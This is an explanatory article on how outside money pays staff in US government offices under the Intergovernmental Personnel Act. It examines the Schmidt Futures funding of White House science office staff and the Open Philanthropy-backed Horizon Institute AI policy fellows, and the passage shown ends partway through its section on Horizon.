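# Outside-funded staff in the White House science office and the dispute over AI policy fellows

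## How can an outside organisation pay someone who works in the US government?

Outside-funded staff work in a US government office while a university, nonprofit or other body pays some or all of their salary. Two groups of them became the subject of a political dispute. In 2022 POLITICO reported that money linked to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had helped pay staff of the White House science office. From October 2023 critics made similar charges about AI policy fellows of the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit started with money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Senator Ted Cruz cited both cases in a single investigation in 2024. Whether this kind of funding is legal depends mostly on which branch of government the person works in and what sort of body pays them.

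The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology, including AI. Congress created it in 1976 as a source of "scientific and technological analysis and judgment for the President" (founding act, quoted in Blevins, 2023, *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*). Its budget covers fewer people than its directors have wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, OSTP has long made up the difference with fellows, employees on loan from other agencies, and people from outside the federal government. Blevins listed these staffing practices, and the conflicts of interest that might come with them, among the issues Congress could take up.

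### An IPA assignment, step by step

The main legal route for borrowing outside staff is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). It lets a federal agency temporarily take in an employee of a state or local government, a university or certain other organisations, or lend one of its own employees to them.

Congress added nonprofits to the IPA only in 1978, and not every charity qualifies. Under 5 U.S.C. 3371, one of the nonprofit's principal functions must be to offer advisory, research, educational or similar services to "governments or universities concerned with public management". Associations of state officials and federally funded research centres also qualify. The statute does not list commercial companies, so they cannot lend their staff under the IPA.

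A nonprofit must show an agency that it qualifies to take part. Since 1997, the agency that wants the person has decided whether the nonprofit qualifies; before then, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, decided. According to OPM's guidance page for agencies, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the nonprofit submits its articles of incorporation, its bylaws, the tax authority's letter confirming its status, and anything else that describes its work for governments or universities. It does not have to submit a list of donors. Approval is permanent, and other agencies may rely on it. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) that the Department of Agriculture's list held more than 1,000 approved organisations.

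The individual must also qualify. The regulation at 5 CFR part 334, OPM's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2019), requires at least 90 days' employment with the home organisation "in a career position". The guidance adds that managers, rather than the employee, should initiate the assignment, and that agencies should not use the programme to help people change careers. A university that lends a professor for two years easily fits this description, but a fellowship that recruits people in order to place them in government fits it less well. It is open to question whether its fellows hold career positions with it.

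The agency and the home organisation then make a written agreement, to which the employee must consent. It covers the duties, goals and supervision, the conflict-of-interest laws that apply, and how the two bodies will split the cost. OPM neither approves the agreement nor receives a copy.

Under 5 U.S.C. 3372, an assignment may last up to two years, and the head of the agency may extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years on assignment, the person must return to the home employer for at least 12 months before taking another. Either side may end the assignment early, and it ends immediately if the person leaves or loses the job with the home employer.

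Most assignees come on what the law calls a detail, which means they remain employees of the home organisation and stay on its payroll. The alternative is a temporary appointment, which makes the person a federal employee on federal pay. Every agency in GAO's review used details, and the question of outside salaries arises only with them.

### Who bears the cost

Federal law (5 U.S.C. 3374) permits a detail "with or without reimbursement" by the agency, which may cover all, some or none of the salary.

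Suppose a university pays a computer scientist $150,000 a year and spends another $40,000 on her benefits. She goes to a federal agency for a year on a reimbursed assignment, under an agreement that the agency will cover her full salary and benefits. The university keeps paying her, and the agency sends the university $190,000, so taxpayers fund the post.

Now suppose a nonprofit lends the agency an analyst on the same pay and benefits, and the agreement provides for no reimbursement. The nonprofit spends $190,000 of its own money, which may have come from a foundation or a single donor, and the agency gets a year's work at no charge. The two assignments may look identical inside the office. A list of staff who "come from" outside organisations therefore does not show how many of them outside money supports, and finding out requires seeing the agreements.

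Many arrangements split the cost. OPM advises that the organisation that benefits more should normally pay the larger share. The Department of Energy aims for the home organisation to pay at least 15 per cent, or $28,500 for the computer scientist. The home organisation paid at least that share in seven of the nine Energy agreements that GAO read, and the department saved an average of about $33,000 per assignment. NASA capped its reimbursement at 90 per cent in 2008, but dropped the cap in 2010 because most of the universities it worked with had no money for their share.

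In GAO's sample of 53 agreements, agencies most often reimbursed all or most of the salary, and in 25 they reimbursed all of it. Posts funded entirely by outside money therefore seem to be the exception, but the evidence is thin. GAO had asked agencies for agreements with varied cost-sharing terms, it warned against generalising from the sample, and it did not study OSTP.

### The ethics rules, and where they stop

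A person on detail is not a federal employee for most purposes, but 5 U.S.C. 3374 applies a long list of ethics and conduct laws to detailees as if the agency employed them. Two criminal statutes on that list matter most here.

One is the conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, which the Office of Government Ethics summarises in *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994). An executive-branch employee may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that will affect the employee's own financial interests or those of certain people with ties to the employee. The law also counts the interests of an outside organisation that employs the person, which is why it matters for assignees. The nonprofit's analyst could not help decide whether her agency should give the nonprofit a grant. The law applies only when the matter is a particular one and its effect on the financial interest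 is direct and predictable. A contract or grant plainly meets that test, but general advice on national strategy may not.

The other statute, 18 U.S.C. 209, makes it an offence for an executive-branch employee to take a salary, or any addition to salary, for government service from any source other than the federal government, except a state or local treasury. The outsider who pays also commits an offence.

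The sensible reading of section 209 alongside the IPA is that the home employer may go on paying a detailee's salary under the agreement, but nobody may top it up as a reward for the government work. Read alone, section 209 would seem to outlaw every assignment in which the agency does not reimburse the employer, since the IPA expressly applies it to detailees. But the same subsection of the IPA provides that a detailee normally draws no pay from the agency and that the agency need not reimburse the home employer, and Congress can hardly have meant to make a crime of an arrangement it authorised there.

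The permission thus comes from the IPA. Section 209 does not list IPA assignments among its exceptions, although Congress did include one for private-sector employees who join an agency under a separate exchange programme. If the sending organisation does not qualify under the IPA, or the person does not really work for it, the outside salary needs some other legal basis. Section 209 offers a few, including exemptions for people who serve the government without compensation and for "special Government employees", a category for experts and advisers who serve for a limited number of days. An agency can therefore take someone on as an unpaid adviser while a company or foundation pays that person, without an IPA agreement.

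Neither statute directly addresses a donor who funds the employer. Suppose the analyst's nonprofit gets its money from an investor with large holdings in AI companies, and she helps to write federal AI policy. Section 208 does not stop her if she, her family and the nonprofit have nothing to gain or lose financially, even if the investor does. Section 209 forbids an outsider's payment only if the employee would commit an offence by receiving it, so it appears not to cover a gift to a nonprofit that then pays a lawful salary. The text does not settle how closely a donor may tie such a gift to a particular person or post.

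The executive branch's standards of conduct also bind detailees, and they give an agency's ethics officials some room to act on apparent conflicts of interest, depending on what the officials know. The minimum contents OPM lists for an IPA agreement include the employer, the salary and the split of costs, but not the employer's funders. Some assignees must file a public financial disclosure report and others a confidential one, depending on the seniority and nature of their duties. These reports cover the assignee's finances, not the funders'.

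Officials at all four agencies in GAO's review said they screened assignees for financial conflicts the same way they screened permanent staff. But in 2017 the inspector general of another agency, the National Science Foundation, which brings in many of its scientists this way, found that the foundation needed better conflict-of-interest controls for staff on assignment.

### Fellows in Congress

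A congressional fellow works temporarily for a member of Congress or a committee while an outside programme pays the stipend. The text of the IPA does not support press accounts that describe it as the law covering such fellows. Its definition of a "Federal agency" includes executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few named legislative bodies, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but not the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. OPM is allowed to add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the Library of Congress, and the 2019 text of OPM's regulation repeats the statutory list without adding to it.

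Section 209, a criminal law, covers the executive branch, independent agencies and the District of Columbia, so a private stipend for work in a Senate office does not breach it. Section 208, also a criminal law, applies to executive-branch employees, according to the OGE summary.

Each chamber of Congress has its own rules for fellows, which its ethics committee interprets. If someone works in the Senate for more than a few weeks on outside pay, their supervisor must report the arrangement to the Select Committee on Ethics. The House accepts fellows who come through an established educational programme and keep drawing pay from their sponsor. Outside pay is therefore normal for a congressional fellow, whereas in an executive agency it needs a specific legal basis. An accusation of breaking the IPA or the ban on salary supplements can make sense for a fellow at OSTP, but those laws do not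 apply to a fellow in a senator's office.

### How many such staff there are

Nobody has a full count for the executive branch. GAO's review, which it published in January 2022, covered the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal property and purchasing. GAO chose them as likely heavy users of IPA assignments. Over the fiscal years 2016 to 2020 they reported 519 incoming assignees between them:

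| Agency or service | Incoming IPA assignees, fiscal years 2016–2020 |
|---|---|
| Army | 174 |
| General Services Administration | 92 |
| Navy | 84 |
| Department of Energy | 70 |
| NASA | 54 |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | 33 |
| Air Force | 12 |

Assignees made up less than 1 per cent of each agency's civilian workforce in any year, though the Defense Department could not supply figures for some of its components. Agencies mostly found them through existing collaborations and personal professional contacts, and seldom advertised the posts, so an organisation with good contacts inside an agency has a better chance of placing someone there. Officials valued the speed of recruiting this way and the access it gave them to specialists they could not otherwise hire.

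OPM's figures were much less complete than the agencies'. The Department of Energy told GAO it had 53 incoming assignees from fiscal year 2016 to June 2019, but OPM's central database showed only one. Agencies had to report assignees on temporary appointments to the database, but not those on detail, and these agencies used only details. OPM officials took the low numbers as a sign that hardly anyone used the programme, so they saw no need to review it.

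GAO recommended that OPM clarify how far assignees may supervise federal employees, and that it collect complete data on people who come in on detail. OPM agreed to the first, and its guidance now says that an assignee may lead a project and assign work but may not rate, reward or discipline staff. It objected to the second because collecting the data would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the programme. GAO replied that the agencies had produced their figures promptly when it asked for them. In its *Appendix* on outstanding recommendations for budget year 2026, OPM still rejects the proposal and plans no action.

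The numbers have probably fallen since GAO counted, at least in science, because the National Science Foundation cut its IPA staff in 2025. Without central data, anyone who wants to know which organisations pay for people in federal offices has to ask each agency for its agreements.

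## What did reporters find about Schmidt money in the White House science office?

POLITICO published two damaging stories about OSTP in early 2022. The first, on 7 February, was about how the office's director, the geneticist Eric Lander, treated his staff, and he resigned that evening. The second, on 28 March, was about money from Eric Schmidt, which was not why Lander resigned. A government lawyer, Rachel Wallace, connects the two stories.

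### Lander's resignation and Wallace's complaint

Wallace was a career civil servant and OSTP's general counsel, its chief lawyer, until Lander demoted her to deputy counsel. *Science Advisor Eric Lander Resigns in Disgrace* (Thomas, 2022) reports that her complaint led the White House to investigate Lander in the autumn of 2021. By December the investigators had concluded that the bullying allegations were credible and that he had violated the White House's workplace policy. They did not find her demotion "procedurally improper", but found that he had punished her in other ways, such as shutting her out of meetings. The White House ordered training for the whole staff and told Lander to hold more meetings with his subordinates. Then someone leaked a recording of a briefing on the inquiry, and 14 current and former staff members described his behaviour to POLITICO. *Biden science adviser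 Eric Lander resigns after violating workplace policy* (Axios, 2022) reports that he was the first person of Cabinet rank to leave the Biden administration.

All the findings that Thomas lists concern conduct, but Wallace's explanation of that conduct involves money. According to FedManager's *Lawmakers Urge POTUS to Nominate OSTP Director Amid Ethical Concerns*, she believed that Lander treated her badly because she kept raising ethical concerns about the office's closeness to Schmidt. If she was right, the head of the office punished its lawyer for doing her job, which would be more serious than anything else in the funding story. But the reported findings of the inquiry neither confirm nor reject her account of his motive.

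*Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, a December 2022 report by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, says Wallace complained about conflicts of interest. Thomas and FedManager both describe a complaint about how Lander treated her, which better fits what the White House investigated. The watchdog may have meant a second complaint.

### Two salaries and a dozen associates

The March story reported that more than a dozen officials in the 140-person office "have been associates of Schmidt's" and that Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, had "indirectly paid the salaries" of two employees. Both quotations appear in Protect the Public's Trust's *Complaint* (2022), which began a later lawsuit over the office's records. The associates made up roughly a tenth of the staff, but "associates" is a loose term. In a longer passage quoted in House Republicans' *Biden's Science Office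 Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation*, POLITICO wrote that they included "some current and former Schmidt employees", which implies that others had never worked for him.

One of the two people whose salaries Schmidt's charity paid was Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt's charity paid salaries of 2 Biden science advisors* (2022) noted that he was by then chief of staff and among the most senior people in the office. Drawing on POLITICO's reporting, Senator Chuck Grassley (2023), an Iowa Republican, wrote in a letter to OSTP that Aidinoff spent six weeks on an FAS fellowship, which ended when he became acting chief of staff. These dates suggest that Schmidt was not paying him while he was chief of staff. On a salary of, say, $150,000, six weeks would have cost about $17,000.

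Schmidt Futures also employed someone who served as an unpaid consultant in the office, according to an unofficial copy of a Verge story. If the firm kept paying that person, it was in effect donating an adviser to the government without going through a nonprofit. The firm also offered a number of OSTP staff fellowships that covered travel to conferences. *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (Winters, 2022), recounts that some of them withdrew on ethical grounds and that the office's lawyers urged at least one to do so. These fellowships were offered to people who already had government jobs, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they paid for the jobs themselves.

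Winters also mentions two officials who kept part-time posts at the Broad Institute, a large biomedical research centre that Lander had headed and whose board Schmidt chaired. This tie to Schmidt is remote, and it is better evidence of the circle Lander recruited from than of who funded his office.

Under Lander, OSTP itself tried to arrange for Schmidt's organisation to pay certain staff, which Wallace thought raised significant ethical concerns, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*. The office had an obvious reason to seek outside money. Its spokesperson told POLITICO, according to Business Insider, that it had an annual budget of $5 million and needed experts quickly for problems such as climate change and future pandemics. At $150,000 each, $5 million pays for 33 people, so most of the 140 staff must have been paid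 by someone else, usually perhaps another federal agency. The two salaries from Schmidt's venture were a small part of the office's extensive use of staff paid by others.

### From Schmidt Futures to the agency

Schmidt Futures was not legally a charity or a foundation, although several news accounts call it one. A Delaware limited liability company, Futures Action Network, operated it, the Tech Transparency Project found. As a company, Schmidt Futures could not lend staff under the IPA. Tom Kalil, its chief innovation officer, explained this rule in a 2019 interview that the watchdog cites, and called the IPA programme "very underappreciated".

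But a company may give money to a nonprofit that can sponsor fellows. Schmidt Futures gave money to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a long-established Washington nonprofit. FAS ran the Day One Project, which supplied policy proposals to the incoming Biden administration and in 2021 opened a "Talent Hub" to place fellows in federal agencies. FAS paid the fellows, and the agencies brought them in through the IPA or another hiring authority. An IPA agreement would have named FAS as the employer and would not have had to mention Schmidt Futures. As a company, Schmidt Futures also did not have to tell the tax authorities whom it funded.

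The route looks lawful in outline, but it is harder to say whether each post met the IPA's conditions. Under OPM's regulation, an assignee should have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the home organisation. According to an August 2021 OSTP email that Grassley describes, Aidinoff would join the office as an FAS "Day One" fellow. This suggests that the fellowship and the government job were to begin together, which would make the 90-day rule hard to meet. But the Talent Hub did not rely on the IPA alone, and Grassley does not raise the issue in his letter.

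### The count in December 2022

Nine months after the first funding story, POLITICO and the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, looked beyond OSTP. POLITICO reported, in a passage Grassley quotes, that Schmidt had helped "to fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials" through FAS. The watchdog group counted at least 24 fellows, including at least six at the Department of Energy. Others worked in the departments of Agriculture, Education and Transportation, the president's budget office, the Federal Trade Commission and elsewhere.

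These are counts of people FAS placed. The watchdog seems to have reached 24 by adding two names that had been removed from FAS's online roster to the 22 still on it. It could show a close personal tie to Schmidt for only a handful of them. One fellow at the Department of Education also advised Schmidt Futures and appeared elsewhere as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow". Another, at the General Services Administration, worked for Schmidt Futures at the same time. That person's name was removed from the roster between 23 and 29 March 2022, just as POLITICO's story came out, and the watchdog suspected concealment. The timing fits that suspicion, but the second name, removed some months later, belonged to a climate specialist with no known link to Schmidt, so FAS evidently took names down for other reasons too.

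Schmidt "helped to fund" all two dozen in the sense that he gave to the common fund that paid them. It is more useful to know how much of that fund was his, but the available answers are poor. Schmidt Futures described itself as "just one of 20 organizations or initiatives" contributing, but the number of donors is little help in estimating its share. Each would have given 5 per cent if all twenty gave equally, but a single donor could also have supplied nearly all the money.

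The Tech Transparency Project thought that Schmidt Futures was playing down its part in the Day One Project. It pointed to an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* that said the firm had "led" the effort to set up the project, and to FAS's 2021 annual report, which lists Schmidt Futures first among its funders. The article is decent evidence that Schmidt Futures was a founder of the project. The order of the list is weak evidence, and neither the watchdog's report nor the firm's statement gives a sum or a percentage.

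### Schmidt's stake in AI policy

Few people would have minded six weeks of outside salary from a donor with no interest in the office's work. Schmidt had a great deal of interest in it. Winters lists a 20 per cent stake in DE Shaw, a $60 billion hedge fund, and investments in three firms that work on AI:

- Sandbox AQ, a spin-off from Google's parent company that combines AI with quantum technology
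- Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military and already had government contracts
- Abacus.AI, a start-up that sells machine-learning tools

Schmidt was a founder and board member of Civis Analytics, a data firm that worked for Biden's 2020 campaign, and he remained a major shareholder in Google.

Schmidt had also helped make federal AI policy himself. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government body that urged Congress to spend hundreds of millions of dollars more on AI. Winters complains that the commission offered few specific protections for individuals. OSTP advises the president on the same subjects. As an investor in AI companies, Schmidt stood to gain if the government bought more AI and regulated it lightly, so people who owed their jobs or travel to him might, consciously or not, favor those policies. Business Insider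 reports that Wallace told POLITICO she and her colleagues had noticed "a large number of staff" with financial ties to Schmidt Futures and "were increasingly concerned" about its influence through them.

The criminal conflict-of-interest law would not have covered much of this, since an FAS fellow did not acquire Schmidt's financial interests merely because Schmidt had given money to FAS. Wallace's concern falls mostly under the less strict rules on the appearance of a conflict, and enforcing those depends largely on how firmly an agency's leaders back its lawyers.

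Evidence that the money changed a decision is much weaker than evidence of the ties. The Tech Transparency Project relies on overlaps. FAS placed a fellow at the immigration service to work on immigration and AI, and Rebellion Defense appeared to have contracts with that service. The Day One Project called for a government technology fund worth $5 billion a year for ten years, and Schmidt seemed to be involved in a private fund on a similar model. One would expect such overlaps if Schmidt were steering FAS for profit, but also if he simply believed in public spending on technology and gave to people who agreed with him. The report's evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

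Its publisher was less cautious. In the press release *TTP Report* (2022), Michelle Kuppersmith, executive director of the project's parent organisation, the Campaign for Accountability, called the arrangement "a misuse" of the hiring programme and said Schmidt was "effectively paying the salaries" of officials who could enrich him. Katie Paul, who directed the project, stayed closer to what the research could support by asking on whose behalf he was acting.

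### The replies, and the email of August 2021

Schmidt Futures responded on the day of the March story. Its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) defends outside funding in general before it defends the firm. It argues that OSTP had been short of money for decades and that philanthropists had pooled funds for government staff for more than 25 years. The 1976 act that created the office urges its director to make full use of the services and personnel of outside organisations, if they consent. These points fairly answer anyone who thought the practice new or improper in itself, but Wallace's narrower complaint concerned one donor with investments in the office's field.

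The firm said that its staff neither made policy at OSTP nor had authority over it, and that POLITICO had given no example of their doing so. According to FedManager, the White House said that Schmidt had no unusual ties to the office and that officials had dealt properly with any ethical issues. OSTP's spokesperson added that its legal counsel reviewed new arrivals for conflicts and ordered recusals where necessary. The lawyers' advice to turn down a travel fellowship partly supports this. But the defence is odd, because the head of that legal team was the person raising concerns, and Lander had demoted her.

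FAS said on its website, which the Tech Transparency Project quotes, that the Talent Hub used "existing federal hiring mechanisms" to place fellows where the need was critical. This matches the most specific claim in the Schmidt Futures statement, that a "neutral party" administered the money "based on need" and that the firm had "no control over specific appointments".

The August 2021 email is the best available test of that claim. Elaine Ho, then OSTP's deputy chief of staff for workforce, wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source for Marc", meaning Aidinoff. She had also contacted the office's usual person at FAS. Read literally, her email describes Schmidt Futures money meant for Aidinoff in particular, which is not how a neutral fund that distributes money by need works.

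Ho may simply have written "Schmidt Futures" when she meant the FAS fund. POLITICO also reported, as Grassley notes, that White House officials sometimes treated FAS and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. If so, her statement could be accurate on this point, but officials who confused the donor with the neutral party probably saw little distance between them. FAS's chairman, Gilman Louie, also had ties to Schmidt. He had served on Schmidt's AI commission and, according to the Tech Transparency Project, was leading the private technology fund linked to him.

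Even read literally, the email does not show Schmidt Futures choosing anybody. The government appears to have picked Aidinoff first and found the money afterwards. The email is therefore consistent with the firm's denial that it controlled appointments, but it casts doubt on the firm's description of a neutral fund. It is not clear why the Department of Energy would have been finding money for a White House post. The department used many FAS fellows, which may explain its contacts, but Grassley (2023), in a companion letter to the department, called its role "unclear" and asked for its communications with both organisations.

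### Letters and a lawsuit

Congress was writing to the White House about bullying at OSTP before the funding story appeared. The House science committee asked for the investigators' report on Lander on the day he resigned, with support from both parties. Three senior Republicans renewed the request in March, as House Science Committee Republicans (2022) announced. The letters did not mention money until after 28 March. Research Professional News' *Politicians demand answers over alleged conflicts of interest* describes Republicans in both chambers pressing the White House for a new director and raising the alleged financial conflicts. Senator Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate commerce committee, also asked for a new director, in a letter that focused on the office's treatment of its staff.

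On 7 April 2022 Protect the Public's Trust, an association of former public servants and other citizens, asked OSTP under the Freedom of Information Act for its correspondence with Schmidt Futures, FAS, Google and more than a dozen other organisations. The group listed Kalil, the Schmidt Futures executive, among the OSTP staff whose messages it wanted. OSTP asked it to narrow the request, and in June estimated that it would finish within four weeks. On 2 December the group sued in federal court, alleging that OSTP had produced nothing and had missed a legal deadline. It asked a judge to order the release of the records, but not to rule on whether anyone had a conflict of interest.

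COSSA's *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*, a newsletter item from an association of social science bodies, reports that Grassley wrote to ten departments, agencies and offices on 10 January 2023, including OSTP, the Department of Energy, the General Services Administration and the Federal Trade Commission. He asked OSTP for a list of everyone there on an IPA assignment, the names of those FAS paid, the agreements behind each post, and all communications with Schmidt's organisations, and gave it two weeks to reply. He was right to ask for the agreements, because they would show who paid for each person.

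Nearly every factual claim about Schmidt in Grassley's letters rests on POLITICO's two funding stories. The lawsuit, which began before the second story appeared, relies on the first. In the letters, Grassley raises "conflicts of interest concerns" but does not accuse anyone of breaking a law. Neither the letters to OSTP and the Department of Energy nor the lawsuit cites a finding by an ethics office, an inspector general or a court against OSTP, FAS or Schmidt Futures. Because Democrats held the Senate, Grassley could not compel the agencies to answer on his own. COSSA doubted at the time that the inquiry would get far. Another Republican senator, Ted Cruz, took the case up again in 2024.

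## What was alleged about the Horizon fellows, and how did Horizon and its funder answer?

In October 2023, a year and a half after its first story about Schmidt's money, POLITICO reported on the AI policy fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a small Washington nonprofit. Much of the fellows' funding came from Open Philanthropy, which directs the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

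### How the fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, got the idea for Horizon in 2019 while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that technical experts with no policy experience were risky to hire, and that he knew of few programmes that could train them. He had no nonprofit at first, so Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the class of 2022.

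Applicants answer written questions, have interviews and complete a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which carries Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort. They need no policy experience. Fellows train part-time from January to March, mostly online, in how the government works and how to write for policymakers. In April and May they approach congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most start work in the summer and stay for a year, with the chance of a second year.

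A fellow in the 2027 cohort will earn $130,000, up from $105,000 in 2023, and receive $17,000 for benefits. Junior fellows, who may work only at think tanks, earn a base salary of $78,000, and pay for a new senior fellow grade starts at $190,000. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

Horizon starts paying fellows when their placements begin. For fellows at federal agencies, this raises the same problem with the IPA's 90-day rule as Aidinoff's FAS fellowship did. Horizon may have a way to meet the rule, or it may place these fellows under another authority. According to the donor directory fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money. If that rules out reimbursement by agencies, donors pay the full cost of these placements.

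By January 2026 Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows and was training another 35, its largest cohort yet, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). According to the July 2026 call, over 90 per cent of alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Neither document breaks the placements down by party or branch. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025) counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce. On those figures, fewer than one in five fellows had gone to a congressional office.

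### The October 2023 report

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, summarised POLITICO's findings that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the work on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on the committee that had just unveiled plans for licensing AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State, and on the House science and Senate commerce committees.

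The placements are the strongest part of the story. The dozen fellows were a tiny share of Congress's staff, but they worked in the few offices where senators were deciding what an AI law should contain.

Lazzaro called the influence covert and described the fellows as "Open Philanthropy-funded", without mentioning Horizon, the organisation that chose, trained and paid them. She also repeated the mistaken idea that the IPA covers fellows on Capitol Hill. Whether it was fair to leave it out depends on how much of Horizon's money came from other donors.

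### Whose money it was

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a funding profile based on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. More than half came from sponsors of donor-advised funds. The sponsor of such a charitable account passes on a donor's gift under its own name, so the original donor need not appear in any public filing.

| Funder | Amount | Share of listed grants |
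|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna | $11.84 million | 39.4% |
| National Philanthropic Trust (donor-advised) | $7.53 million | 25.0% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation (donor-advised) | $6.45 million | 21.5% |
| Vanguard Charitable (donor-advised) | $3.40 million | 11.3% |
| Two smaller donor-advised sponsors | $0.31 million | 1.0% |
| Five other funders | $0.55 million | 1.8% |

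One of the five other funders is the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which gave $100,000. Money openly connected with Moskovitz and Tuna therefore makes up just under 40 per cent of the total. If all the money from the donor-advised funds were also theirs, their share would be about 98 per cent, but the true share is probably well below that. The Chronicle names the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as another supporter, but no grant under that name appears in Grantable's list, so it may well have given through one of the sponsors of those donor-advised funds.

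The list also omits the start-up grant, which the Examiner puts at $2.9 million. Horizon spent only $222,005 in 2022, far too little to pay a class of fellows, so Open Philanthropy probably paid for that class outside Horizon's accounts. Adding the grant to both the couple's contribution and the total raises their known share to 45 per cent.

The dates of the grants are less clear. Grantable and the Examiner both put the $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, but Horizon's total revenue that year was only $4.4 million, according to Grantable. Its 2022 revenue was $11,937,990, exactly the sum of the Good Ventures grant and the $100,000 from the Action Fund. Horizon seems to have booked the grant in 2022, perhaps on a promise that Good Ventures paid the next year. If so, 2022 revenue cannot include the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's $6.5 million, which Grantable lists under that year.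 That grant is also larger than Horizon's entire 2023 revenue. The listed grants total more than Horizon's revenue for the three years, $29.4 million, so some of them must belong to other years or other accounts. The Good Ventures share is still about 40 per cent when measured against revenue instead of listed grants.

When the October 2023 report appeared, calling Horizon's fellows Open Philanthropy's was only a slight simplification. The two grants that Horizon appears to have booked in 2022 made up at least 73 per cent of all the revenue it had recorded by the end of 2023, before counting the start-up grant. By 2024 its funding had changed and was harder to trace. No grant from Good Ventures appears in that year, and donor-advised funds supplied 97 per cent of the listed money. Horizon ended the year with $20 million in assets, enough for nearly four years' spending at the 2024 rate, which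 should make it easier to refuse a donor who makes demands.

Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows and their placements, so anyone can find out where many of them work. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon turns down donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. Judging by the filings, though, the complaint that Horizon's funding is unclear to the public is fair. A reader could trace most of the money to one couple in 2023 but almost none of it to a person in 2024, and only Horizon or the donors can supply the missing names.

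### What the funder stood to gain

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a little-known nonprofit laboratory. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 until 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of the rival AI company Anthropic, where he later went to work. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

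The OpenAI money was a gift, and the board seat had ended two years before POLITICO's story. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is more serious. In October 2023 he owned part of the company, whose value AI legislation could raise or lower, while his foundation was the main known source of pay for staff in the offices drafting that legislation. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits personally if Anthropic does well, though his charity will have more to give away.

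Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, objects to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest. The Examiner quotes him as saying that the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress", which he calls a conflict of interest. His objection applies to Horizon, but "the AI industry" is a poor description of Horizon's funders. Horizon says it takes no corporate money, and Moskovitz was an investor in one AI company and has a long record of giving to causes that could not enrich him.

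Stretton's words fit the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) programme much better. AAAS, a large scientific society that has long sent scientists to work in Congress, placed AI fellows there with money from technology companies. A company that pays for a congressional AI fellow has a direct commercial interest in what the office does, without an investor or foundation in between. Judged on financial interest alone, the AAAS arrangement is therefore harder to defend than Horizon's. Horizon differs in that its largest known funder also has firm opinions about what AI policy should be.

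The programmes are also linked by funding. According to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon has granted $150,000 to AAAS; $240,000 to TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices; and $544,000 to FAS, the nonprofit in the Schmidt case. Horizon may have been paying them to employ or place some of its own fellows. If so, the name of a fellow's programme does not reliably show who funds the fellow's salary.

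### Who directs the fellows, and who applies

Horizon's main answer is that the host organisation entirely directs a fellow's work. It also told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions. The host surely does give the orders, since a senator can ignore a fellow's memo or end the placement. But an adviser's influence comes mostly from knowing more than the boss does, which lets the adviser choose which experts to call, which options go into the memo, and which clauses to flag as unworkable. A fellow can affect a bill in these ways while acting honestly and under full supervision.

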